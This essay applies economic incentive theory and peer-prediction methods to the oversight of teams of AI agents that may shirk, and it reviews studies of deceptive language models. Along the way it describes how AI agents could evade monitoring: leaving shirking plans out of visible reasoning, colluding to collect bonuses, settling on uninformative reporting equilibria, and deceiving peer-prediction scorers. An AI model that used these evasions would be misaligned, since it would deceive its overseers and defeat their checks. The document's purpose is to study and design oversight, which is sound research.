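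Visible reasoning can be stronger evidence that an agent shirked than that it worked. Rauba and colleagues pointed out that an agent's explanation may differ from the reasoning that produced its answer. Suppose A's text mentions a plan to skip the tests in 30% of the cases where it shirks and 1% of those where it works. If B initially puts the chance that A shirked at 10%, seeing such a plan raises it to 77%, but seeing none lowers it only to 7%. Penalizing A whenever it mentions such a plan also gives it a reason to leave the plan out.

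The overseer also has to make sure that B can tell whose work it is seeing. If each agent edits the code under its own account, the version history shows who made each change. If they all share an account, B may see that an agent broke the program but not which one.

Some evidence arrives too late for B to use in its forecast. Logs are available while A works, and B can run tests as soon as A submits the fix, but a user's complaint may arrive weeks later. The complaint may still help the overseer judge how accurate the forecast was.

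Even with access to all these records, B may not use them. Reading a long log takes computing time and fills B's context window, and B may have its own part of the project to finish.

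## Why would an agent bother to watch, and who checks that it did?

If the overseer scores B's forecast about A, B has some reason to look at A's work, because a better-informed forecast scores higher on average. But in this example the gain is small, and it shrinks as A becomes more reliable.

### What a look is worth

Suppose B can forecast 0.90 without looking, or pay a cost of 1 to get the signal that is right 80% of the time. On 74% of projects the signal is good, and B's forecast rises by 0.073. On the other 26% it is bad, and the forecast falls by 0.208. With the quadratic score, the average gain from looking equals the average squared change in the forecast:

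0.74 × 0.073² + 0.26 × 0.208² = 0.0152.

To repay B's cost of 1, the overseer has to multiply the score by about 66. She could save herself the audit by scoring B's forecast of the project's outcome. But A's work changes the chance of success by only 0.3, so B's forecast moves only 0.3 times as far. The gain drops to 0.0014, and the multiplier rises to 733. This table shows how both figures depend on how often A works:

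| A works on | Gain if the overseer audits A | Multiplier | Gain if she uses the project's outcome | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of projects | 0.0900 | 11 | 0.0081 | 123 |
| 90% | 0.0152 | 66 | 0.0014 | 733 |
| 99% | 0.0002 | about 4,600 | 0.00002 | about 52,000 |

Watching becomes less useful as the team works better. There is less shirking to find, and because B's signal is sometimes wrong, a bad signal hardly changes B's forecast. Cutting A's shirking from 10% to 1% reduces the value of a look to about a seventieth of what it was. If B's signal were never wrong, the value would fall only to about a tenth.

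If A works only because B might catch it shirking, B has less reason to look as A shirks less. With a multiplier of 66, B loses more by looking than it gains once A shirks on fewer than 10% of projects. B then stops looking, and A can shirk unnoticed. The multiplier therefore limits how far the scheme can reduce shirking, and reducing it to 1% of projects would take a multiplier of about 4,600.

The payments also do little to reward watching. With a multiplier of 66, B collects about 61 per project but could collect 60 without looking. The overseer could charge B the 60 in advance, but B would then lose more than 56 whenever it saw a good signal but A had shirked. If she can audit only one project in ten, the multiplier has to be ten times larger.

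Using the project's outcome has a further drawback, because B's own effort affects how easy the outcome is to forecast. The project succeeds 77% of the time if B works and 47% of the time if it shirks, and the outcome is harder to forecast when the odds are nearly even. With the multiplier of 733, B therefore earns about 53 more from its score by working, which is what the overseer wants. But suppose a harder project succeeds half the time if both agents work, one time in five if only one does, and never if neither does. B would then earn about 74 more from its score by shirking, because a probable failure is easier to forecast than an outcome with nearly even odds.

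Joyee Deb, Jin Li and Arijit Mukherjee studied a conflict of this kind in a 2016 article on peer evaluation in firms. They found that if one worker produces and another evaluates, the firm can get efficient effort by combining the evaluations with public measures of performance. But if every worker does both, the firm can't separate the incentive to work from the incentive to evaluate honestly, and a one-off contract is inefficient.

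### Planted lapses

Another approach is to make sure there is always something to find. In *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman, 2012), the overseer makes the monitor responsible for monitoring, even though only the monitor sees the evidence and looking takes effort. Rahman's 2010 draft illustrates the problem with a restaurant owner who hires someone to check the till against the bills every night. If she pays him a bonus for reporting a mismatch, he will report one without counting. If she pays him the same whatever he reports, he has no reason to lie, but no reason to count either.

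She solves this by occasionally taking money from the till without telling him. On those nights she pays him only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he doesn't. He has to count the money to know which report will earn his wage.

Applied to our example, the overseer asks A to work on 90% of projects and secretly tells it to shirk on the rest. B has no task here except to watch A. She pays B whenever its report matches what she asked of A, and she pays more for the rarer case:

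- If she asked A to work and B reports work, B gets s/0.9.
- If she asked A to shirk and B reports shirking, B gets s/0.1.

If B guesses, its expected reward is s whichever report it makes. If it looks, and its signal is right 80% of the time, its expected reward is 1.6s. Looking therefore adds 0.6s, so s must be at least 1.67 to cover a cost of 1. At that minimum, B gets 1.85 for correctly reporting work and 16.7 for correctly reporting shirking, or 2.67 per project on average.

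If the overseer tells A to shirk only one time in a hundred, the payment for catching it rises to 167, but B's average pay stays at 2.67. Part of the advantage over the quadratic score comes from the formula, which pays B only for distinguishing shirking from working. An overseer who audited A could use the same formula. But with planted lapses she doesn't need to audit A, because she already knows when she told A to shirk. Planted lapses also keep shirking from becoming so rare that B stops watching.

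A also needs a reason to obey. The overseer can pay A only when she asked it to work and B reports that it did. If working costs A 20 and raises the chance of a good report from 20% to 80%, the payment has to be 33.3. She can reduce B's effort by having it check only some projects, chosen at random without A knowing which. If B checks one project in ten, A's payment for a good report has to rise to 333.

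Rahman shows that the principal can't eliminate lapses entirely. If A always worked, B would know what to report without looking, and then A would shirk. But she can make lapses as rare as she likes if she can make the payments large enough. In our example, each planted lapse reduces the project's expected value by 30 and saves A 20 in effort, for a net loss of 10. Rahman suggests that the principal could avoid even this loss by asking A to do something harmless instead, such as changing the color of his socks. That would work only if B couldn't see the socks without also checking the work.

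The scheme relies on strong assumptions. The overseer has to commit to the payments in advance and be able to prove later what she requested. A and B must care only about their average income, so that B accepts a small chance of a large payment. As with Obara and Rahman's secret principal, A also mustn't tell B what the overseer asked it to do, or both could collect their pay without working or looking. Rahman replies that keeping quiet is still an equilibrium, but that gives little assurance to an overseer whose agents share a message channel.

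Versions of this arrangement are widely used. Rahman cites airport security, where screening software adds images of bombs to X-ray pictures, and police departments that left wallets of marked money near patrol officers to see whether the officers would turn them in. On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, clients who want images checked include some whose quality they already know.

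B may find a shortcut in its watching, as A did in its work, but this need not matter. If an easier way of inspecting A's work never changes what B reports, whatever A does, it detects shirking just as well as a proper look, so the overseer has no reason to object. If the shortcut does change B's reports, she can detect it by varying what she asks of A, and make it unprofitable. Rahman proves that with large enough payments and a finite number of possible actions, she doesn't need to be able to detect every departure from watching, as long as, for each way of shirking, some occasional behavior by teammates would reveal it.

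Alchian and Demsetz wanted the monitor to own the firm. Rahman points out that in his example, a monitor who had to pay A out of his own pocket would save money by never confirming A's effort once A had made it. This holds if the two won't meet again, because otherwise A could retaliate.

### A chain that starts with the overseer

So far, watching has been an extra task, but in much skilled work people learn to judge a colleague's task by doing their own. *Monitoring Hierarchies in Knowledge Production* (Ichihashi, Li and Zou, 2026) gives the example of software engineers, who often understand related parts of a system better than outside evaluators do. The overseer then doesn't have to reward watching separately. But B's judgment of A is useful only if B has worked, and B's incentive to work may depend on somebody else's judgment of B.

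In their model, each task is to find the answer to a question with two possible answers. An agent that works pays a cost c and learns the answer, while one that shirks submits an uninformative one. Tasks lie along a line, and the answers to two tasks at a distance d agree with probability

½ + ½e^(−λd),

where λ sets how quickly tasks become unrelated as the distance grows. The overseer knows the answer at one end of the line, which represents her own expertise.

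Suppose she pays A a bonus b if its answer matches hers. A shirker's answer matches half the time, so A will work if

(½ + ½e^(−λd)) · b − c ≥ ½ · b,

which means that b must be at least 2c · e^(λd). If work costs 20 and the answers to the two tasks agree 80% of the time, e^(−λd) is 0.6 and the bonus is 66.7. An agent that works gets it four times in five, or 53.3 on average. If the two tasks had the same answer every time, the average payment would be 40, and if their answers agreed only 60% of the time, it would be 120.

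Suppose B's task is one step further along the line, so that its answer agrees with A's 80% of the time but with the overseer's only 68% of the time. Comparing B's answer with the overseer's would cost her 75.6 on average, while comparing it with A's costs 53.3. She does better to check A herself and then use A's answer to check B, which brings the average cost for both agents to 106.7.

She could pay even less by using B's answer to check A as well. Suppose A gets its 66.7 only when all three answers match. As long as B works, this gives A just enough reason to work, and A's average pay falls from 53.3 to 42.7. But mutual checking also allows everyone to shirk together. If A expects B to shirk, A can expect 6.7 from working and 16.7 from shirking. If B expects A to shirk, B will shirk too, because its answer will match A's half the time whatever it does.

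Ichihashi and colleagues want to rule this out without relying on agents to expect the best of each other. They require that the only rationalizable outcome is for everyone to work. An outcome is rationalizable if it survives when agents discard any choice that does worse than another whatever their teammates do, then repeat this with the remaining choices until none can be discarded. In the chain, A's pay depends only on its own answer and the overseer's, so A works whatever B does, provided its bonus is slightly above 66.7. B can infer this, so B works too.

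They prove that the cheapest contract of this kind is always a chain. It starts with the agent whose task is closest to what the overseer knows, and she uses each agent's answer to check the next. She doesn't use the information about A in B's answer, which costs her 10.7 per project in our example. In return, no agent's reason to work depends on an agent further down the chain.

The chain also affects which tasks an organization takes on. Checking is easiest when tasks are similar, but the overseer learns most when they are spread out. In one of the paper's examples, with four agents, the best spacing between tasks would be 0.222 of the line if enforcing effort cost nothing, but the cost of incentives reduces it to 0.157. The overseer therefore explores too little of what lies far from her own expertise.

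The overseer can reduce this distortion by secretly duplicating some tasks. It usually gives agents well-spaced tasks, but occasionally assigns two of them the same or nearly the same task, with a large bonus for matching answers. No agent can be sure that a teammate isn't working on its question. Ichihashi and colleagues show that as these duplicates become rarer and the bonuses larger, the average payment approaches its minimum, which is 40 per agent when work costs 20. Like Rahman's planted lapses, the method relies on rare, large payments and on agents not sharing information with each other.

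Side deals are a more serious threat to a chain. *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains* (Strulovici, 2021) assumes that guardians have no ethical motives and that any two neighbors in the chain can negotiate to avoid a punishment that would leave them jointly worse off. Monitoring is then impossible unless rewards or punishments are unbounded.

### Judging others as evidence of work

If B can judge A's work only by doing its own, B's accuracy about A is evidence that B did its own work. This is an inference from the model of Ichihashi and colleagues, in which agents submit answers to their own tasks and make no forecasts about each other, but the same logic applies to forecasts. For example, if B has written its half of a program, it knows which inputs A's half must handle and can tell whether A has dealt with them. If B skipped its own half, it would have to guess.

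Suppose B's judgment of A agrees with an audit 80% of the time if B worked and 50% of the time if it shirked. If the overseer starts out 90% sure that B worked, a single match raises this to 94% and a single mismatch lowers it to 78%, and neither change is large enough to act on. But if B either worked on all of the last ten projects or shirked on all of them, eight matches out of ten raise the overseer's confidence from 90% to 98%, and five out of ten lower it to 49%.

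Scoring B's forecasts against audits of A could give the overseer two results from each audit, one about A's effort and one about B's. It also gives B another reason to do its own task, since an agent that shirks loses the knowledge it needs to forecast well.

The overseer can't infer that B did its own work from the fact that B judges A well if B could have read A's log or asked C for its opinion instead. An honest and diligent B could also judge A badly because their tasks have little in common. The overseer gets better evidence by asking about details that B would come across only in doing its own part.

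### A duty that nobody carries out

An overseer who wants effort but doesn't need information may be able to get that effort without anyone watching. *Individual accountability in teams* (Marx and Squintani, 2009) studies an overseer who isn't allowed to punish anyone without proof that this person shirked. It gives union contracts and Italian labor law as real examples of this restriction. If two agents have to work and output is low, she knows that somebody shirked but can't prove who, so she can't punish either, and both shirk.

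Marx and Squintani's solution is to make each agent also responsible for monitoring the other and reporting any shirking. In their model, output is high if both agents work and low otherwise, and an agent that monitors a shirker always obtains proof. Suppose output is low and B has no proof against A. Then either A shirked and B failed to monitor it, or A worked and B shirked. B neglected part of its assignment in both cases, so the overseer can punish B without knowing which part.

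If work costs 20 and monitoring costs 1, a penalty above 21 is enough to make both agents work:

- An agent that neither works nor monitors always pays the penalty, so it would do better to spend 21 and do both.
- Once both agents have ruled out doing neither, an agent that monitors but doesn't work can't escape the penalty, because its teammate either worked or has proof against it.
- That leaves only the choices in which both work, so there is nothing for monitoring to find, and each agent saves the 1.

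The agents break their contracts by not monitoring, but the overseer can't prove it while output is high. The outcome is better than if she had promised to monitor the agents herself, because she would then have to do so some of the time.

The argument relies on monitoring being able to prove that a teammate shirked. If it could prove only that he worked, it wouldn't help, because B's lack of proof after low output could mean that B did everything he should and A shirked. The argument also relies on low output proving that somebody shirked. In our running example, one project in five fails even if both agents work, so an agent with no evidence after a failure may have done nothing wrong. Marx and Squintani say that an earlier version of their paper extends the qualitative results to random output and monitoring.

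Large teams are also difficult because every agent has to be responsible for monitoring every other, which makes 90 monitoring duties in a team of ten and 9,900 in a team of a hundred. If courts refuse to enforce assignments that cost more than the agent's wage, the overseer has to pay for all these duties, even though nobody performs them. Marx and Squintani show that in a large enough team, these payments exceed the value of the extra output, unless the value of effort grows very quickly with team size.

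### The option to watch

Monitoring can also be a right instead of a duty. In Park and Song (2025), *Non-Monitoring Monitoring in Teams*, agents may monitor each other, and the overseer promises a bonus to anyone who proves that a teammate shirked. She pays it only if the project succeeds.

Take two agents with the same kind of tasks as in the example of Winter's model, where the project succeeds only if every task does and shirking halves a task's chance of success. Work again costs 20 and monitoring 1. As before, a wage of 40 on success is enough only for an agent that expects its teammate to work. Now let the overseer raise the wage to 41 and promise a bonus of 100 for proof of shirking, which an agent that monitors a shirker finds 80% of the time. Each agent then expects the following:

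| The agent's choice | If its teammate works | If its teammate shirks |
|---|---|---|
| Works, doesn't monitor | 21 | 0.5 |
| Works and monitors | 20 | 39.5 |
| Shirks, doesn't monitor | 20.5 | 10.25 |
| Shirks and monitors | 19.5 | 29.25 |

An agent that is confident in its teammate should work without monitoring, and one that has doubts should work and monitor. Shirking is never the best choice, whatever the agent believes about its teammate. Since each agent can infer that the other will work, neither monitors, and the overseer never pays the bonus.

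The bonus has to depend on success, so that an agent has a reason to work even when it is sure its teammate won't. If the overseer paid the bonus for any proven report, an agent that expected its teammate to shirk could monitor the teammate, collect the bonus and still shirk itself.

Without the bonus, the overseer would have to pay one agent at least 80 to work regardless of what the other did, for a total of 120. With the bonus, she pays 82 in total, and Park and Song prove that she can bring this as close to 80 as she likes. They also prove the corresponding result for teams of any size in which each agent's effort is worth more when others work too. They contrast this with Rahman's work, where the overseer needs some monitoring to take place, and with Marx and Squintani's, where she relies on penalties.

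She has to promise a larger bonus as the wage gets closer to 40, and agents may collude to collect it. Suppose they agree that A will shirk while B works and gathers the proof. Together they expect 60 after costs, compared with 42 if both work, so they have an extra 18 to share. Park and Song's result doesn't rule out such a deal, because it covers only agents who choose separately.

Neither scheme gives the overseer informative cross-forecasts, because B never looks at A's work. The prospect of a bonus or penalty may deter A from shirking deliberately, but if A skips a check because it misread its instructions, B will have nothing to report.

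## Can forecasts be scored when nobody learns what each agent did?

In the schemes so far, the overseer could score B's forecast against an audit of A, the project's outcome or a lapse she had planted. Sometimes she has none of these, because checking A's work would take as much effort as redoing it and the outcome arrives too late. She can then use peer prediction, which scores an agent's report by how well it predicts another agent's report and doesn't require her to learn the truth.

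### Two witnesses and no audit

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser designed the method in *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (2005) for settings such as online reviews, where a product may have no objective quality to check a review against. Paying reviewers to agree with each other would not make them honest. In the 2004 version, they give the example of an eBay seller with an excellent record. A buyer who has a bad experience still expects the next buyer to have a good one, so a reward for agreement would lead her to hide what happened.

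Teammates who watch a reliable colleague have the same problem. Suppose B and C each get a signal of A's work that is right 80% of the time, and they make their mistakes independently. A works with probability 0.9, as before. In 100 projects, they can expect the following:

| | C sees a good signal | C sees a bad signal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| B sees a good signal | 58 | 16 | 74 |
| B sees a bad signal | 16 | 10 | 26 |

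When B sees a bad signal, the chance that C saw one too is 10 in 26, or 38%. If the overseer paid for agreement, B would therefore report a good signal. But 38% is still well above the usual 26%, and peer prediction makes use of that difference:

1. B and C separately report what they saw.
2. The overseer turns B's report into the forecast that an honest B would make about C. If B reports "good", the forecast is a 0.78 chance that C reports "good" too. If B reports "bad", it is 0.62.
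3. She scores this forecast against C's actual report, using a proper scoring rule. She scores C against B in the same way.

With the quadratic score, B can expect these payments if C is honest:

| B reports | Score if C reports "good" | Score if C reports "bad" | Average if B saw a good signal | Average if B saw a bad signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "good" | 0.953 | 0.386 | 0.831 | 0.735 |
| "bad" | 0.852 | 0.621 | 0.802 | 0.763 |

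Whatever B saw, it scores 0.028 more on average by reporting the truth. The same holds for C if B is honest, so honest reporting by both is an equilibrium. B doesn't have to calculate anything, as long as it trusts the overseer to turn its report into the right forecast. Miller and colleagues prove that honest reporting is an equilibrium for any finite number of signals, if each signal leads to a different belief about the other agent's report.

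The overseer can score a cross-forecast in the same way. If B assigns probability x to A having worked, B should expect C to report a good signal with probability 0.2 + 0.6x. A cross-forecast of 0.69 for A becomes a forecast of 0.62 that C will report a good signal, which the overseer can score without finding out what A did.

To make this conversion, the overseer has to know how accurate C is. Suppose she assumes 80%, but C is right 90% of the time and B knows it. After a bad signal, B's probability for A is 0.69, so B expects C to report "good" with probability 0.65. B's expected score is highest if it states 0.76 for A, because the overseer will convert 0.76 into 0.65. B may also know something about A's habits that the overseer doesn't. For this case, Miller and colleagues suggest also asking raters for their prior beliefs, preferably before they see what they are rating.

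Peer prediction also gives B less reason to look than an audit would. C's signal is a noisy indication of what A did, so looking moves B's forecast of C's report only 0.6 times as far as it moves B's forecast for A. The average gain from looking falls from 0.0152 to 0.0055, and the multiplier needed to cover a cost of 1 rises from 66 to 183.

The gain from honesty shrinks further as A improves. If A works 99% of the time, B earns only 0.0005 more by telling the truth than by lying, compared with 0.028 before. If A always worked, B could learn nothing about C's mistakes from its own, and the overseer would have no correlation to use.

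### When everyone says "worked"

B has a reason to be honest only if it expects C to be honest. If C reports "good" on every project, B earns 0.953 for reporting "good" and 0.852 for reporting "bad", whatever it saw. Always reporting "good" is therefore another equilibrium. Each agent earns 0.953 this way, compared with an average of 0.813 for honest reporting, and neither has to look at A's work. Always reporting "bad" is a third equilibrium, though each agent earns only 0.621.

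*Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (2016) names these rival equilibria as one of two main obstacles to using peer prediction in practice. The other is that the overseer has to know the agents' prior beliefs. The paper also cites laboratory evidence that people don't always tell the truth under peer prediction, and suggests that the rival equilibria may be part of the reason.

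*A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* (Prelec, 2004) describes a method that avoids the second obstacle. Each respondent gives an answer and predicts how others will answer. The method gives high scores to answers that are more common than respondents collectively predicted. Respondents who honestly give a minority answer can therefore score well, and the overseer doesn't need to know anyone's prior.

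But *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (Dasgupta and Ghosh, 2013) points out that this guarantee requires a very large number of respondents, which a small team can't supply. A later version for small groups removes that requirement, but it gives the highest possible reward to agents who all give the same answer every time. The payments in Amravati also combined answers and predictions, but participants never saw the formula, so they had little chance to discover such a shortcut.

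An overseer with even one noisy signal of her own can avoid the problem. Wang and Pfeiffer propose using such a signal as a proxy for the truth and asking agents to forecast it. For example, the overseer might run a quick test of A's work that is right 80% of the time. If she scores B against the test instead of against C, honest reporting still earns B 0.813 on average, but always reporting "good" now earns only 0.806, because the test result doesn't depend on what the agents report. If she has no signal, she could give one agent a share of her profit, so that it benefits when she is well informed, and use that agent's signal as the proxy.

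### Comparing one project with another

Dasgupta and Ghosh use a different remedy, which applies when agents judge many similar tasks. Two agents who always report "good" agree just as often whether they are reporting on the same project or on different ones. Honest agents agree more often when they report on the same project, because they are looking at the same work.

In the simplest version of their rule, B earns 1 if its report on a project matches C's. The overseer then takes one of B's reports on a second project and one of C's on a third, and deducts 1 if those match. In our example, the average scores are:

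| What both agents do | Agreement on the same project | Agreement across projects | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report what they saw | 68% | 61.5% | 0.065 |
| Always report "good" | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Report "good" at random, 90% of the time | 82% | 82% | 0 |
| Report the opposite of what they saw | 68% | 61.5% | 0.065 |

The rule also gives B a reason to report a bad signal when it expects C to disagree. Each of B's reports counts once toward the bonus and once toward the deduction. After a bad signal, the chance that C reports "bad" is 38% for this project and 26% for another. B therefore gains 0.12 on average by reporting "bad" and loses 0.12 on average by reporting "good".

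If an agent's signal is right with probability p and A works with probability w, honest reporting earns an average of

2 · (2p − 1)² · w · (1 − w)

per project. (The formula printed in the paper lacks the factor of 2, which follows from an earlier step of its proof.) An agent that doesn't look earns 0 on average. To repay a cost of 1 for looking, the overseer has to multiply the score by only about 15, and B's average pay is then no more than that cost.

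Always reporting "good" is still an equilibrium under this rule, because if C does so, B earns 0 whatever it reports. But it no longer earns more than honesty. Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that no equilibrium gives any agent more than the one in which everyone makes full effort and reports truthfully, even if agents differ in ability. They also show that the overseer can make this essentially the only equilibrium by ensuring some chance, however small, that each task goes to a trusted agent who reports honestly and is right more than half the time. The overseer doesn't need to know which agent that is.

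These results assume that an agent that makes no effort learns nothing and can only guess. But B and C may both see something irrelevant without effort, such as whether A's log is longer than usual. Suppose half of all logs are long, and both agents report "good" for those and "bad" for the rest. Their reports always match on the same project and match half the time across different projects, so each agent earns 0.5, nearly eight times what honest work would earn. The rule rewards any agreement that is specific to a project, even if it is unrelated to A's effort. Copies of one model might use the same irrelevant clue without coordinating.

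*Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Parkes and colleagues, 2016) extended the idea to reports with more than two possible values, such as "careful", "hasty" and "skipped". No equilibrium under its rule scores higher than honest reporting, and honest reporting always scores higher than reporting without looking. *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (2021) explains that the overseer has to know which pairs of reports occur together more often than chance would predict, for example whether one agent's "hasty" makes another's "skipped" more likely. Shnayder and colleagues also give a version that learns this from reports on many tasks, with a slightly weaker guarantee.

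### Language models that predict each other's answers

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, applied peer prediction to AI models. They wanted to evaluate and train models that are stronger than any judge available to check them. Several models, called participants, answer the same question. A separate and possibly much weaker model, the expert, then estimates how likely one participant's answer is, with and without seeing another's. A participant's score for helping to predict a target's answer is

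log Pr(target's answer given source's answer) − log Pr(target's answer),

where the source is the participant being scored. The score is positive if the source's answer made the target's answer less surprising to the expert.

With natural logarithms, this comes to 0.06 for B and C when both report "good", 0.39 when both report "bad" and −0.18 when they disagree, so agreement on the rarer report earns more. Honest agents average 0.013, which is the mutual information between their reports, a measure of how much one reveals about the other. *Securely Trading Unverifiable Information without Trust* (2019) uses mutual information to explain why such payments favor honesty. Processing a report can't make it more informative about another agent's report.

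Qiu and colleagues state that honest answers are an equilibrium, and that no other equilibrium gives any agent a higher reward. This claim assumes that all participants and experts share a prior, meaning they agree on how likely each combination of honest answers is. The expert is also a player in the game and is rewarded for accurate predictions. If B and C always reported "good", a well-trained expert would learn to predict this, and B and C's scores would fall to 0. An expert that still predicted honest reports would give them 0.06 each time, more than four times the average score for honesty. Qiu and colleagues did not train their experts on these rewards, so their experiments didn't include this safeguard.

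They also prove an approximate result for agents whose priors differ, but it needs a large and diverse pool of participants and experts. The required number depends on how much beliefs vary. With two possible answers, if the constants that measure this variation add up to 1 and a participant may gain up to 0.1 by lying, the formula gives about 630 participants and as many experts for the result to hold with 95% probability. Fewer might be enough, but the theorem doesn't cover an ordinary team.

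In the training experiment, Qiu and colleagues made a model with 8 billion parameters less truthful by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then tried to undo the damage without correct answers. Four copies of the model, one of them instructed to deceive, answered questions from a set of about 37,000, and an expert model with 135 million parameters scored the answers. The researchers trained the damaged model on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the higher-scoring one in each. The model regained most of its lost accuracy. Training on a model judge's ratings worked less well, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters.

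Qiu and colleagues also compared peer prediction with model judges by instructing copies of the same model to be either honest or deceptive. Judges did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction got better at telling honest from deceptive models as the size gap between participants and expert widened, and it worked even when the participants were more than 100 times larger. This may be because a strong expert can work out much of the answer alone, while a weak one has to rely on what participants tell it. Honest participants would then help a weak expert more, and deceptive ones would mislead it more.

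The advantage depends heavily on the choice of expert. In another test, with participants of 0.5B to 8B, the researchers measured how closely each method's scores tracked whether an answer was correct:

| Size of expert or judge | Correlation for peer prediction | Correlation for a model judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.135B | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.36B | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5B | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1B | 0.05 | 0.12 |
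| 3B | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7B | −0.16 | 0.24 |

Correlations with a yes-or-no result tend to be low, so the comparison between methods matters more than the size of the figures. The 7B judge did best, and peer prediction with a 7B expert favored wrong answers. An overseer whose judge is about as capable as her agents would probably do better with the judge than with peer prediction. Otherwise, Qiu and colleagues recommend testing several experts on a small set of questions with known answers.

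Scores can also favor deception when it is common. With four 8B participants and a 7B expert, a single deceptive participant scored lower than the honest ones, but two or three deceptive participants scored higher. With a 0.36B expert, honest participants scored higher when one or two of the four were deceptive, and results were mixed when three were. How well scores track accuracy also depends on the subject. Across topics in mathematics, the correlation between average scores and accuracy was 0.80, but it was 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 for general knowledge.

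All of these experiments scored participants' answers rather than their effort. A participant can score as well by guessing correctly as by working carefully, and may score badly despite careful work if it can't answer the question. To find out whether A shirked, the overseer would have to ask teammates what they saw A do and score those reports, which Qiu and colleagues did not test.

### Beliefs that reveal an agent's type

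An overseer can also learn about agents from what they believe about each other. The economists Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean showed in the 1980s that when agents' private information is correlated, an overseer can generally design payments that get them to reveal it. Bergemann and colleagues apply this idea to AI agents whose goals and abilities are unknown. In their model, an agent's type covers its goals, abilities and beliefs, including its beliefs about other agents.

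In their two-agent example, introduced earlier, an H agent thinks its partner is H with probability 2/3, while an L agent is certain its partner is H. The state is 1 if both agents are H and 0 if one is L. The overseer wants both agents to choose the action that matches the state, but each agent gains 1 from choosing action 1 in either state.

The overseer asks both agents for their types and treats each answer as a forecast of the partner's. If an agent reports a type that puts probability β(H) on H and β(L) on L, and its partner reports type t, its score is

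2β(t) − β(H)² − β(L)².

This is another form of the quadratic rule, and gives these scores:

| The agent reports | Partner reports H | Partner reports L | Average for an H agent | Average for an L agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | 7/9 | 1/9 | 5/9 | 7/9 |
| L | 1 | −1 | 1/3 | 1 |

If the partner is honest, an H agent gains an average of 5/9 − 1/3 = 2/9 by telling the truth, and an L agent gains an average of 1 − 7/9 = 2/9.

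The overseer then tells both agents to choose action 1 if both reported H, and action 0 otherwise. If both obey, each agent's reward is its score multiplied by a positive number Λ, minus 1 if the action was 1. The subtraction cancels the agent's private gain from action 1, so its total payoff depends only on its score. If either agent disobeys, both get a reward of minus infinity. Honest and obedient agents therefore do what the overseer wants in both states.

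Proposition 7 in the paper extends this to any number of agents and any finite set of types that the overseer considers possible. If different types of the same agent always hold different beliefs about the others, she can get the agents to follow any rule that they are able to carry out. An agent might still gain by lying, because she cancels the private payoff of the type it reports, not of its true type. Let M be the largest such gain and δ the smallest loss in score from misreporting, before the score is multiplied by Λ. Then an agent does best by reporting truthfully if Λ is at least M/δ. With M = 10 and the example's δ of 2/9, M/δ is 45. If the two types instead assign probabilities of 0.67 and 0.68 to having an H partner, δ falls to 0.0002 and M/δ rises to 50,000.

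The proposition requires the overseer to know what each type believes. Suppose an L agent in the example is only 80% sure that its partner is H, but the overseer scores it as if it were certain. The agent expects 0.60 from reporting L and 0.64 from reporting H, so it lies. This happens whenever an L agent's confidence is below 5/6. Bergemann and colleagues note that Qiu and colleagues don't need this knowledge, because their expert estimates how one answer bears on another. An overseer of newly trained models would have trouble knowing what each possible type believes about its teammates.

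She also needs to be able to offer arbitrarily large rewards. Bergemann and colleagues argue that this is more plausible for AI agents than for people, because a larger reward in training doesn't have to cost money. But a larger Λ won't change what an agent does if the agent doesn't care about the reward or if training has stopped.

Even when both conditions hold, honesty may not be the only equilibrium. In the example, suppose one agent always reports L and the other always reports H. The first earns Λ and would earn 7Λ/9 by switching to H. The second earns Λ/9 and would earn −Λ by switching to L. Neither gains by switching, the reports carry no information, and both agents choose action 0 even in state 1. Bergemann and colleagues leave ruling out unwanted equilibria to future work.

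The scheme's main limitation for detecting shirking is that rewards depend on the actions agents take, so the overseer can punish disobedience only if she sees it. If she wants A to run the tests but sees only the finished code, she can't tell whether to apply the penalty. The scheme reveals an agent's hidden type, such as what it knows or wants, but does not by itself reveal hidden effort.

To deal with hidden effort, the overseer needs signals from agents who saw A's work. She could score B's and C's reports across many projects to keep them honest, and pay A based on those reports. If B is honest, paying A 33.3 whenever B reports "good" is just enough to make A work, as with Rahman's planted lapses. But as A shirks less, B's and C's signals become less correlated. Once A works on 99% of projects, B's average score for looking and reporting honestly falls from 0.065 to 0.007, and the overseer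 has to multiply B's scores by about 140 instead of 15 to keep B looking.

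## When would agents misreport one another?

Teammates usually have interests that a proper scoring rule doesn't include. B may be competing with A for a bonus or counting on A not to report B's shirking.

### Running down a rival

Suppose A and B have both worked, each has seen a good signal of the other's work, and each honestly forecasts 0.97 for the other. The overseer gives a prize of 40 to whoever gets the higher forecast and tosses a coin if they tie, so each expects 20. If B lowers its forecast for A to 0.96, B wins the whole prize. Even with the multiplier of 66 that made B willing to look, this lie lowers B's expected score by less than 0.01. A has the same reason to undercut B, so the forecasts could fall a long way even though both agents worked.

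*Tournaments and Office Politics* (Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm, 2010) found that people competing for a prize disparaged each other's work, and that expecting this made them work less. The following details come from their 2007 working paper of the same title. In sessions of eight, 160 students spent half an hour printing letters, addressing envelopes by hand and stuffing them. Then they went around the room, counted each other's envelopes and rated the quality of one from each box on a scale from 0 to 1. An experimenter acting as supervisor did the same, as did a US Postal Service letter carrier who had no stake in the results.

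Some students earned a piece rate of $1 per envelope, adjusted for quality. In the two tournaments, the best producer also got $25. The supervisor alone decided the first tournament. In the second, pay depended on the average of all eight assessments, so students could improve their chances by marking down their rivals.

| Average per student | Envelopes completed | Adjusted for quality by the letter carrier | Adjusted for quality by peers |
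|---|---|---|---|
| Piece rate | 13.7 | 11.1 | 11.7 |
| Tournament, supervisor decides | 14.8 | 12.3 | 11.3 |
| Tournament, peers' ratings count | 12.3 | 9.6 | 7.6 |

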